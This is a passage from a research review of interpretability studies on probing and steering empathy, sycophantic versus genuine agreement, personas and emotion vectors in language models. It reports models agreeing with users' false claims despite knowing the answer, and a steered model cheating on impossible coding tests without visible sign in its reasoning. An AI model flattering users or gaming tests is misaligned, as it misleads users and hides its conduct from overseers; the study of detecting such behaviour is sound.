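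The evidence linking the empathy score to behaviour comes from 12 completions that Phi-3 wrote for the scenarios. People rated each completion 0, 1 or 2 for empathy, and the ratings correlated with the scores from Phi-3's layer-8 direction at r = 0.71. With so few completions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The completions were short texts about what to do, not moves in the game, so "behaviour" here means what a model writes about its choices.

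Cadile then scored the same 12 completions with the other two models' probes. The correlations with the ratings fell to −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin, and Qwen's probe classified only 42% of the completions correctly as empathic or not. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy in its own coordinates, which makes one model's direction meaningless in another. However, the three models' activations have different lengths (3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers), so Phi-3's activations can't be projected onto Qwen's direction. Qwen's probe must have scored Qwen's own activations on the completions. If so, the probe ranked the 15 test pairs perfectly and then failed on new texts about the same kind of scenario. That would be a failure to generalise, which is more worrying than the mismatch Cadile describes. Twelve completions are too few to be sure, though, because the confidence interval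 for Qwen extends up to about 0.5.

The steering results were mixed:

| Model | Average success | Success in the suicide scenario | Effect of steering away from empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 50% | stayed coherent |
| Phi-3-mini | 61.7% | 50% | stayed coherent |
| Dolphin | 94.4% (adding empathy only) | 83.3–100% (adding empathy only) | empty replies, repeated words, fragments of code |

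Cadile suggests that the suicide scenario resists steering because it is critical for safety. A simpler explanation may be that all three models already wrote empathic replies there without steering, which left little room to add more. If "success" means that the text moved in the intended direction, a 50% success rate is no better than chance.

### Whether the probe found "genuine empathic reasoning"

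Cadile argues from Dolphin's result that the probes capture "genuine empathic reasoning" rather than a by-product of safety training. The argument against safety training is reasonable, since Dolphin was trained to drop its guardrails and still separated the texts as well as the other models did. But it does not account for the possibility that all three models were simply recognising two kinds of writing.

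This possibility is hard to dismiss because the probed models read the texts but didn't write them. Any empathic reasoning that led to the texts took place in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4 Turbo, whose activations Cadile didn't record. Dolphin could have told the texts apart as a reader would, without any inclination to be kind. The completions that Phi-3 wrote itself are better evidence, but they too were rated on their text.

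Models also wrote both kinds of text by following an instruction. Text from a model that reasoned its way to compassion would have received the same training label as text from a model that imitated compassionate reasoning because its prompt asked for it. The study lacks the third group of texts that a fair test of "genuine" would need, in which a model followed a caring script and the result read like the empathic texts.

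All 12 completions had negative scores, between −10 and −24, and the more empathic ones were less negative. Cadile takes this as a sign that the probe measures "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy. The negative signs are weak evidence for this. A projection measures distance from the point where every activation is zero, which is not a neutral reply, and adding a constant to all the scores could make them positive without changing their order.

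The better evidence for Cadile's reading is in the prompts. One prompt asked for compassion and the other for efficiency, so warmth and task focus changed together. Suppose each text has coordinates (warmth, task focus), and the empathic texts average $(1, -1)$ while the others average $(-1, 1)$. The direction is the difference between these averages, $(2, -2)$, so more warmth has the same effect on the score as less task focus. A warm reply in a conversation with no assigned task, at $(1, 0)$, scores 2. A reply that is equally warm because the task is to follow a caring script, at $(1, 1)$, scores 0.

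The probe could therefore give the scripted reply to the grieving user a lower score than the uninstructed one because of the task, and a researcher might mistake this for a difference in sincerity. A nurse wholly focused on the job of comforting a patient would get the same low score, so a difference in scores needs to be interpreted as carefully as a tie.

The study does support the claim that each model's activations contain a direction that separates texts written under these two prompts, with few errors and without relying on a list of obvious words. In the models that stayed coherent, the direction also had some influence on what they wrote.

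### Empathy scores from human replies

Two later studies use replies that people wrote in online peer support instead of instructed examples. Both use EPITOME, a scheme for rating whether a reply expresses an emotional reaction, interprets the other person's situation, or explores it with questions. They therefore study empathy as it is communicated in text. By contrast, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

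Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, made a separate direction for each EPITOME category in three open models. The directions for emotional reactions and interpretation pointed partly against each other (cosines of −0.25 to −0.32), and those for interpretation and exploration did so more strongly (−0.45 to −0.53). Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards questions raised its exploration rating by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered its emotional reactions rating by 0.225. A single empathy score would hide this trade-off, because a reply that names the grieving user's pain could get the same total as one that asks about her father.

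The study also found that prompts giving the model a persona changed the empathy ratings substantially, but the three empathy directions together captured only about 3% of the squared shift in activations at layer 15. That is still far more than the less than 0.1% that three random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space would capture. If a caring script acts like these persona prompts, an empathy score would not measure most of its effect on the activations. It is unknown how much of the other 97% reflects how the reply was produced, because the personas also changed the wording, which itself shifts the activations.

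Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used a stricter test than removing keywords. A separate model turned each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and Jisun subtracted the part of the empathy score that the embedding predicted. Two kinds of expressed empathy were still detectable in all three models: conveying an understanding of the other person's experience, and responding to it with emotion. The activations therefore contained information about empathy that the embedding lacked, though this may only have been features of the text that the embedding missed.

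Jisun also found that the direction for conveying understanding differs depending on whether the model is reading or writing. One direction came from activations just before a reply, and another from the tokens of replies that the models generated themselves. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only 0.13 to 0.20. Cadile's direction came from reading, so by analogy it may be a poor measure of a model's state as it writes to the grieving user.

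Human readers were also an uncertain standard. Six volunteers compared pairs of replies that Jisun had built to differ in warmth, and they gave the intended answer in 23 of 42 judgements, which is close to guessing. A researcher would have to show that readers can detect a difference when there is one before using their judgements to show that two replies are equivalent.

### What a trait inventory can say about sincerity

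*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses the same procedure to sort traits by whether a model shows them without being asked. The researchers made vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge rated each trait from 0 to 100 in the model's ordinary replies, and again while the researchers steered the model with the trait's vector at up to 2.5 times its original length.

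| Label | Ordinary rating | Average gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable examples | 1 | 5, plus "evil" |

The procedure depends heavily on a model's willingness to perform the trait, as the attempt to extract "evil" shows. When its instructions included the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples, so there was nothing to average. The researchers then took a vector from a version of the model that other developers had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. This raised the average rating for evil to 62, although ratings varied enormously between replies. Failing to extract a trait therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

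Empathy was natural in both models, which shows that they write empathic replies when no prompt asks for them. This is relevant to the first sense of "performed", but it doesn't show that the empathy is sincere in any deeper sense. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician, and the models' defaults matched those judgements on 16. Zeng and colleagues conclude that defaults reflect the norms that developers trained the models towards. A trained habit of sounding caring would also produce the label "natural".

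The inventory includes a trait close to sincerity, "authentic/dependable", which the researchers describe as communicating sincerely and being reliable. This trait was natural in both models. But the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the models under test, and it saw only the text. A high rating therefore means that a reply sounds sincere, and a good performance would also sound sincere.

"Protocol-rigid", the trait of sticking to scripts and checklists, was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, but its vector may not detect the scripted reply to the grieving user. The trait is described as visibly following a script and dismissing nuance, and its opposite is a clinician who uses structure as a guide and adapts the wording. A script followed with tact would therefore fall at the opposite end. Another of the inventory's questions is "Do you actually care about me, or are you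 just programmed to say that?" The researchers use it to test for excessive intimacy, so the judge rates how familiar the answer sounds, not whether it is true.

For a natural trait such as empathy, a model already writes highly rated replies with and without an instruction to be empathic. A researcher could adapt the procedure to make the missing comparison between these two groups. Instead of subtracting cold replies from warm ones, the researcher would match the two warm groups for wording and empathy score, then look for a direction that separates them.

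## Adding directions: genuine and sycophantic agreement

Nobody appears to have looked for such a direction between two groups of caring replies, but a similar experiment exists for agreement. A language model may agree with a user who is right, or with a user who is wrong even though it can give the correct answer. Both replies repeat what the user said. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared the activations in the two cases. They found a general agreement signal shared by both early in the network, and directions that separated them deeper in.

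### Two replies that both agree

The experiment used questions with known answers, such as subtraction problems, the meanings of Spanish words and the countries that cities belong to. In each conversation, the user states a belief about the answer and asks what the model believes. The reply either repeats the claim or doesn't, and is either correct or incorrect, which gives a grid of four cells:

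| User's claim about 18 − 12 | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | genuine agreement |
| 5 | 5 | sycophantic agreement |
| 5 | 6 | correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | incorrect disagreement |

A model that accepts 18 − 12 = 5 might be bad at arithmetic. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model could answer when the user made no claim. It had to give the right answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts and assign that answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up. Sycophantic agreement on these questions is performed in the sense that the model asserts something it doesn't represent as true, or at least wouldn't say without the user's claim.

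The two kinds of agreement differ slightly in wording, because one reply contains a 6 and the other a 5. The model probably didn't write the thousands of sycophantic replies, since it agreed with almost none of the false claims on these questions when it generated its own answers. The researchers seem to have built the replies from templates and inserted them as the model's turn in the conversation. If so, the activations show how the model processes a false concession inserted in its turn, which may differ from how it processes one it produces under pressure.

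*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions on which a user's wrong opinion changes the model's answer. Its knowledge test is also stricter, because the model must stay correct when the answer options are swapped. How often a user can change the answer depends on the model. When the user pushed back without saying anything of substance, Llama 3.1 8B gave up a correct answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, compared with 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

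### One agreement signal early, two directions later

For each kind of agreement, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer by subtracting the average activation on all other replies from the average on replies of that kind. They read the activations at the end of the reply. The choice of token mattered a great deal. In one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on arithmetic was 0.97 at the last token and 0.68 two tokens earlier.

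In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.07. From layer 30 onwards they partly realigned. Four other models showed the same general pattern.

The AUROC rose over the same stretch, from between 0.6 and 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 to above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The early figures look like moderate success at telling the two kinds of agreement apart, but they needn't mean that. Each AUROC compares one cell of the grid with the other three together. Suppose the four cells are equally common and a direction responds only to agreement. Sycophantic replies then tie with genuine ones and outrank every disagreement, so the AUROC is

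$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 0.83$$

The early layers could therefore score as they did without separating the two kinds of agreement at all. But to reach 0.97 in the later layers, the direction has to rank sycophantic replies above genuine ones at least 91% of the time.

Classification counts for Llama 3.3 70B fit this reading. In layers 5 to 20, agreement and disagreement were confused in only 80 of 40,000 replies, but only 53% of the 20,000 agreeing replies were correctly classified as genuine or sycophantic. In layers 65 to 80, 93% of the agreeing replies were classified correctly.

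A monitor that read a single agreement score from the early layers would score genuine and sycophantic agreement the same. Reading a second direction from deeper in the network would separate them without a nonlinear probe. This is the same situation as in the worked examples of tied scores, but measured in a real model.

The study also included praise, such as calling a mathematics professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement at every layer, with cosines below 0.2. A single sycophancy score therefore probably combines several signals. One vector can still steer them all, as Anthropic's does. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this works because a difference of means computed from mixed examples overlaps with each component.

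### Truth or motive

Genuine and sycophantic agreement differ in whether the user's claim is true. The second direction could therefore represent whether the claim is true and have nothing to do with why the model agreed.

A small model with two coordinates shows how much truth alone could explain. Let the first coordinate be 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. Let the second be 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. With equally common cells, the difference-of-means direction for genuine agreement is

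$$(1,1)-\left(-\tfrac{1}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)=\left(\tfrac{4}{3},\tfrac{4}{3}\right)$$

The direction for sycophantic agreement works out as $(\tfrac43,-\tfrac43)$. Dropping the common factor of 4/3 gives these scores:

| Reply | Activation | Agreement alone, (1, 0) | Genuine direction, (1, 1) | Sycophantic direction, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
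| Correct disagreement | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each direction ranks its own kind of agreement above everything else, and the two are at right angles, although nothing in the activations represents a motive. The changes across layers also follow. If the truth coordinate has size $t$ instead of 1, the cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{1-t^2}{1+t^2}$$

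A truth signal 0.07 times the size of the agreement signal gives a cosine of 0.99, and one 0.93 times the size gives 0.07. So we would expect the measured cosines if agreement were present from the start and a separate truth signal grew to nearly the same size by layer 25, then shrank relative to agreement.

This would make the same approach less useful for empathy. A caring reply makes few claims that could be true or false, so a truth signal would barely help distinguish a sincere reply from a scripted one.

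Vennemeyer and colleagues offer causal evidence that each direction mainly affects the behaviour it is named after. They added each direction to the model's activations while it answered, and measured which behaviours changed. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the next most affected behaviour by 1.0. The least selective result was for the genuine direction in Llama 3.1 8B, which changed genuine agreement by 7.6 points and another behaviour by 2.2.

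However, the filtered questions limit what this test can show. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. A general push towards agreement could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and a push away from it could lower only genuine agreement. The researchers added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one, so a single agreement signal could have produced the same selective pattern.

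A harder test left room for both behaviours to change. It used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter. Before steering, 49.8% of the replies agreed with a false claim and 6.2% with a true one. Steering changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Steering in Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
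| Add sycophantic direction | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Subtract sycophantic direction | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Add genuine direction | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Subtract genuine direction | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The effects are small, but a single agreement signal does not easily explain them, since it should have moved both columns together. Separate signals for agreement and truth do. The sycophantic direction, (1, −1), pushes the model towards agreement and away from truth. If the user's claim is false, both pushes favour repeating it, and if the claim is true, they cancel. The genuine direction, (1, 1), pushes towards both agreement and truth, so both pushes favour repeating a true claim and they cancel on a false one.

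The researchers also deleted the directions for one kind of agreement from the activations, and could still detect the other kind in later layers. I would expect the same result for any two directions at right angles, whatever they represent. I am therefore confident that the models have more than one agreement signal, but the causal evidence doesn't show whether the difference between the signals is one of truth or motive. Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret their results as support for viewing sycophancy as "an induced policy, not just an echo bias", though they leave open how it relates to honesty and deception.

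They also tested conversations in which a user presses a false assumption over several turns, using directions computed from labelled replies to the same benchmark. Adding the sycophantic direction made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. But the number of times the model reversed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, so only the measure of when the model gave in clearly separates the two directions.

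### Other evidence on what the direction reads

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies. This suggests that sycophantic agreement isn't just agreement plus falsehood, because an ordinary truth probe should detect that combination. The mismatch was larger in chat models than in the base models they came from, so later training may have made models represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. However, a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so some shared truth direction exists.

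*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that the failure comes from the probes, because probes with access to the full activations also learn task-specific features that don't transfer. The study reports a transfer AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma when using a smaller set of directions common to lying and sycophancy. It also found that, across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) most important for one behaviour also mattered for the other. The two studies are compatible if sycophancy shares only part of its representation with other falsehoods.

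A model can defer to a user's taste in films without saying anything false, so studying opinions helps separate sycophancy from factual error. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions and found that their representations were more unified in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B. A representation shared by both can't track only factual truth, so the Gemma result is some evidence for a representation of deference, though the shared representation could also be of agreement in general.

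*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering against it reduced a model's agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30% under neutral prompts, but by only 3% under the casual prompts used to derive the direction. Testing only on casual prompts would have made the direction seem far more selective than it was.

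Whether a model knows the truth also seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will give in to the user. In *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026), a score for how well a model represented the correct answer under a neutral prompt predicted later sycophantic agreement with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.58 in three models. Sycophantic agreement must depend mostly on something else, perhaps on how the model processes the user's claim.

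A cleaner experiment, which Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't run, would hold truth constant by using only true claims. For each question, the researcher would first check whether the model also agrees when the user's claim is false. If it does, its agreement with the true claim may be deference that happens to be correct. If it doesn't, its agreement probably comes from its knowledge of the answer. Both groups of replies would be true and similarly worded, so a direction that separated them couldn't be tracking truth. It might still be tracking confidence, since models may agree with false claims more often on questions that are hard for them.

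### Persona coordinates

Vennemeyer and colleagues used correct answers to sort replies into groups. Empathy has no correct answers to check against, so a researcher who wants to score a reply on several directions needs another way to choose those directions. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived them from how a model's activations vary as it plays different characters.

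For sycophancy, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer 12 questions as each of five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five blunt ones, such as a critic and a sceptic. They also included the default assistant. They then built the coordinates in four steps:

1. They averaged the layer-14 activations over each character's replies, which gave one role vector per character.
2. They subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one, which is called centring. What remains is how each character differs from the rest.
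3. They found the principal components of the centred vectors. The first is the direction along which the characters vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
4. They projected the activations of new replies onto the first three components, and trained a linear probe on the three resulting numbers.

Two replies that have the same score on the first component can still differ on the second or third. The probe uses only these three numbers, rather than all 3,072 in the full activation, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn quirks of its training data, such as topic or format, that don't help on other data.

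Mahadik and Skapars built a second set of coordinates from eight deceptive and seven honest characters. They evaluated both sets on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. Persona coordinates improved the AUROC for most pairs of datasets, especially where a probe on the full activations had done badly. They sometimes lowered it when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, which makes sense if the full probe had relied on quirks of that dataset. A combined set, built from both groups of characters, also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

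The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes on the full activations transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, which again suggests that sycophancy isn't a single thing inside the model. But some of the test sets were tiny. The smallest had 11 examples of each class, and at that size the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Individual improvements could therefore be luck, so the overall pattern deserves more weight. The researchers also checked a larger model, Llama 3 8B, but according to an appendix the characters' replies came from the 3B model, so this wasn't a fully independent replication.

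None of this work used matched replies. A flatterer and a critic write very different things, and the coordinates may largely describe those differences. Centring the role vectors also removes most of any trace that following an instruction leaves on all of them, much as subtracting cold replies from warm ones does for a persona vector. The coordinates may therefore miss what distinguishes a scripted reply from an uninstructed one.

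### Removing one direction at a time

A researcher can keep looking for directions until none are left, instead of choosing a few in advance. Malik and ElSherief (2026) applied this method, called iterative nullspace projection, to personas in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same mathematics problems with and without an instruction to respond in one of six ways, such as using emoji, writing in Chinese or sounding frustrated.

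First, they trained a linear probe to detect the instruction from the activations. They then removed the probe's direction $w$ from every activation $h$:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The result has no component along $w$, so the same probe no longer works on it. They trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. At layer 20, this took 18 to 23 rounds in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

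The number of rounds is a poor measure of how many dimensions a persona occupies, so it doesn't show that a persona occupies 20 or 30. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess once the two classes have the same average. Removing the single difference-of-means direction makes the averages equal, at least on the examples used to compute it. Trained probes usually point in other directions because they also cancel noise, so each round removes only part of the difference between the averages. In Llama, 12% to 25% of the length of the difference-of-means vector remained after the last round.

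The later directions affect behaviour. As Malik and ElSherief used more of the emoji directions to amplify the persona, the average number of emoji in Llama's replies rose from 9.5 to 13.5. This could mean the later directions represent further aspects of the persona, or that together they recover more of the one difference in averages.

The most useful result for tied scores is what remained after the linear signal had gone. Malik and ElSherief trained three kinds of probe on the remaining activations from Llama and tested them on new examples, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5:

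| Probe | Accuracy across the six personas |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.49–0.55 |
| Small neural network | 0.63–0.77 |
| Classifier using distances between examples | 0.73–0.79 |

As in the four-reply example, these activations contained a distinction that linear probes missed, but only after the researchers had removed the linear part. The nonlinear signal was less useful for steering. When Malik and ElSherief found the directions with a small neural network instead of the linear probe, steering worked about as well as before for most personas and clearly improved only when amplifying Chinese.

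These results apply only to prompts, because the researchers averaged the activations over the input. That input included the persona instruction, so the probes could have been detecting its words. In the grieving user's case, the probes would then be detecting the caring script, which anyone with access to the prompt could read. The relevant test would apply the same procedure to the tokens of two matched replies, but nobody appears to have run it.

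### Curved representations

A nonlinear probe can also help when a single property varies along a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.2 1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had it predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the true distribution. The "belief" in the title is the model's implicit estimate of the distribution, including its average and spread.

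The researchers varied the average from 300 to 700 and kept the spread constant. The activations formed a smooth curve. Nine linear probes, one for each average, together identified the right average with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby averages and performed worse on more distant ones. Each probe captured a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve.

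The curve matters when steering the model. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues first pushed the activations halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. This centred the predictions on 500 but left them much too spread out. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to its original value.

If a trait such as warmth had this shape, a score along one straight direction could be the same for very different replies. For example, cold activations might lie at (−1, 0), moderately warm ones at (0, 1) and very warm ones at (1, 0), on a half-circle, with the first coordinate as the warmth score. A reply that is moderately warm throughout has an average activation of (0, 1), so it scores 0. A reply whose first half is cold and whose second half is very warm has an average of (0, 0), so it also scores 0. The second coordinate distinguishes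 the two replies. It also shows that the second reply's average lies off the half-circle, where no single token's activation would be.

It is unknown whether warmth or any other trait of a reply lies on a curve like this. Sarfati and colleagues studied only number sequences, with no matched replies. They note that natural language is harder to study because it rarely has a quantity that a researcher can vary as smoothly as an average.

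## Emotions expressed and emotions held back

A reply might express warmth while the model represents its speaker as irritated. To detect this, a researcher needs separate measurements of the emotion the text expresses and the emotion it leaves out. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for both in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one set of directions for emotions that shape the coming words, and another that responds when someone holds an emotion back. They found no convincing evidence that the model has a lasting emotional state.

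### Emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "loving" and "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's plan to put up a fence. The researchers told it to convey the character's emotion through actions, thoughts and setting, and never to name it. They ran the 1,200 stories for each emotion back through the model, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and then averaged across the stories. From this they subtracted the average for all the emotions to get an "emotion vector".

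The vectors also picked up variation unrelated to emotion. To remove it, the researchers ran unemotional dialogues through the model and found the principal components that together explained half of the variation in the activations. They then removed these components from each emotion vector, just as Malik and ElSherief removed a probe's direction from activations, so variation along these components does not affect the score. The main findings were the same without this step.

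A persona vector comes from a model instructed to show a trait, whereas an emotion vector comes from a model writing stories about characters who feel an emotion. But those characters generally also show the emotion in the same story, so the emotion vector can't distinguish feeling from showing.

The vectors respond to more than individual words. When a user claimed to have taken the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, although nothing else in the message changed.

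Emotion vectors also influence behaviour, sometimes without leaving a trace in the text. In one experiment, Claude faced coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector from its activations, and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one transcript where it cheated, its reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation. Because the researchers added the emotion signal themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often calm text accompanies a strong signal without intervention.

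### Before the reply begins

To separate the user's emotion from Claude's, the researchers wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. They took one reading at the full stop near the end of the user's message and another at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The "loving" vector was substantially more active at the colon than at the full stop for all eight prompts.

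Some of these messages called for care, such as one from a user whose boss had fired him after fifteen years. Others didn't, like those from a user who had learned that honey from Egyptian tombs was still edible and another who had to write a boring report. The rise may therefore reflect Claude's usual friendly manner as much as concern for a particular person.

The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over them. Readings at the colon correlated with these averages at r = 0.87 (about 76% of the variation), compared with r = 0.59 (about 35%) for readings at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts are a small sample, and some vectors may give higher readings than others on everything Claude writes, which would raise the first correlation even if readings at the colon didn't predict the tone of a particular reply. Still, the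 model seems to set much of a reply's emotional tone before writing its first word.

Nobody appears to have measured the "loving" vector on a scripted caring reply, but it would probably rise there too. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the emotion vectors are "local", meaning they track whichever emotion matters for the words the model is processing or about to produce. A caring script makes caring words likely, just as a message from a grieving user does.

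Other observations support this inference. When the researchers measured the vectors' activity in transcripts from Claude's training, most activations occurred while Claude was reading emotional material in the prompt or writing in an emotional tone that the task required, as in role-play. So the vectors can evidently activate even when Claude is asked to express an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also explain that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

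If the inference is right, a sincere and a scripted warm reply would get equally high scores because the model uses a representation of warmth to write warm words, whatever led it to write them. In the earlier derivation, the scores tied because the researcher pooled the two kinds of reply.

A high "loving" score can also accompany flattery, so the highest-scoring reply may be the least honest. One user believed that their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active while Claude acknowledged this belief, and less active while it gently offered another explanation. Adding the vector made Claude encourage a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters, and subtracting it made Claude's disagreement blunter.

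### Whose emotion the model represents

To find separate directions in Claude for the two speakers' emotions, the researchers randomly assigned emotions to a person and an AI assistant in dialogues, pairing, for example, an excited person with a melancholy assistant. They computed vectors for each speaker's emotion separately on the person's turns and the assistant's turns.

For a given emotion, the vector for the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same whether the person or the assistant was speaking, and so was the vector for the other party's emotion. But these two vectors were almost at right angles to each other. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave very similar vectors, so the model distinguishes the current speaker's emotions from the other party's and has no separate direction for the Assistant's emotions.

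After the greeting "Hi, Claude", steering with the present-speaker vector for fear made Claude plead for help, while steering with the other-speaker vector for fear made it reassure the user that they were safe. The other-speaker vectors also seem to include part of a typical reaction to the emotion. The one for anger was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36) and "guilty" (0.34). A measure of the user's emotion is therefore not completely separate from a measure of Claude's response to it.

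Using the other-speaker vectors to measure how strongly the model represents the user's grief probably wouldn't distinguish an attentive reply from a mechanical one that follows the caring script. The model has to represent her grief in order to name it, even when it is following the script.

The choice of vector also matters more for care than for most emotions. On prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, readings from the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors agreed fairly well on average (R² of 0.66), but much less for "loving" and "calm". Two researchers measuring lovingness in Claude with different vectors could therefore disagree about which replies have equal scores.

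In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) tracked the user's emotion from the message to the reply in a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. While writing the reply, the model gave 1.89 times as much attention per token to the emotion-related parts of the user's message as to the rest. The average cosine with the direction for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the message to 0.125 in the reply. It fell most for fury and anger, and rose slightly for gratitude.

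This fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost track of the user's emotion, since a comforting reply to a furious person shouldn't itself be furious. Bollepally and her co-authors computed these figures by running each reply's text through the model without the conversation, so they describe the reply's wording more than the model's state while writing it.

Something outside the emotion vectors could still mark a speaker as the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) broke down the activations of Gemma 3 4B into a large set of directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with some of these features made the model act more like its default assistant. At the two later layers studied, such features were active for the default assistant and, to a lesser extent, for assigned personas such as an English teacher, but not for characters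 in stories. Reading these features alongside an emotion vector might help tell the Assistant's warmth from a fictional character's. But there were only five such features at one layer and two at the other, and they would probably be less useful in the example of the grieving user, where the Assistant gives both replies.

### The search for a lasting state

A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while giving someone directions to the station. The emotion vectors don't persist like this, because they track the emotion in the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not that emotion affected what the speaker was saying.

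The researchers built dialogues in five conditions, and each dialogue began with a description of how one character felt. They then trained a single linear probe on that character's turns from all five conditions to identify which of 15 emotions had been described. They tested the probe on the held-out 10% of the data, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Condition | What the character says | Accuracy |
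|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Words that fit the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hidden | Words that show a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | Everyday talk about something else | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, story | A story whose characters show a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | Remarks about someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The probe did slightly better on hidden emotions than on expressed ones, but it could have been right without the model maintaining any state for the character. The opening description stated the real emotion, and attention could carry that information to any later token.

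The characters' words may also have contained clues to the emotion. In four of the conditions, the model that wrote the words was given the character's real emotion, which could have influenced its phrasing even where the instructions forbade any hint. For the neutral topic, the researchers instead added new descriptions to existing unemotional dialogues. Those words shouldn't depend on the emotion, and accuracy was much lower, at 0.386.

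That figure is still almost six times chance. It is also the study's closest result to a surface match, because the described emotion varied while the dialogue gave no sign of it. It suggests that activations on neutral words retain some trace of an earlier description. The trace could be a state that affects the character's behaviour, or it could just be left over from processing the description.

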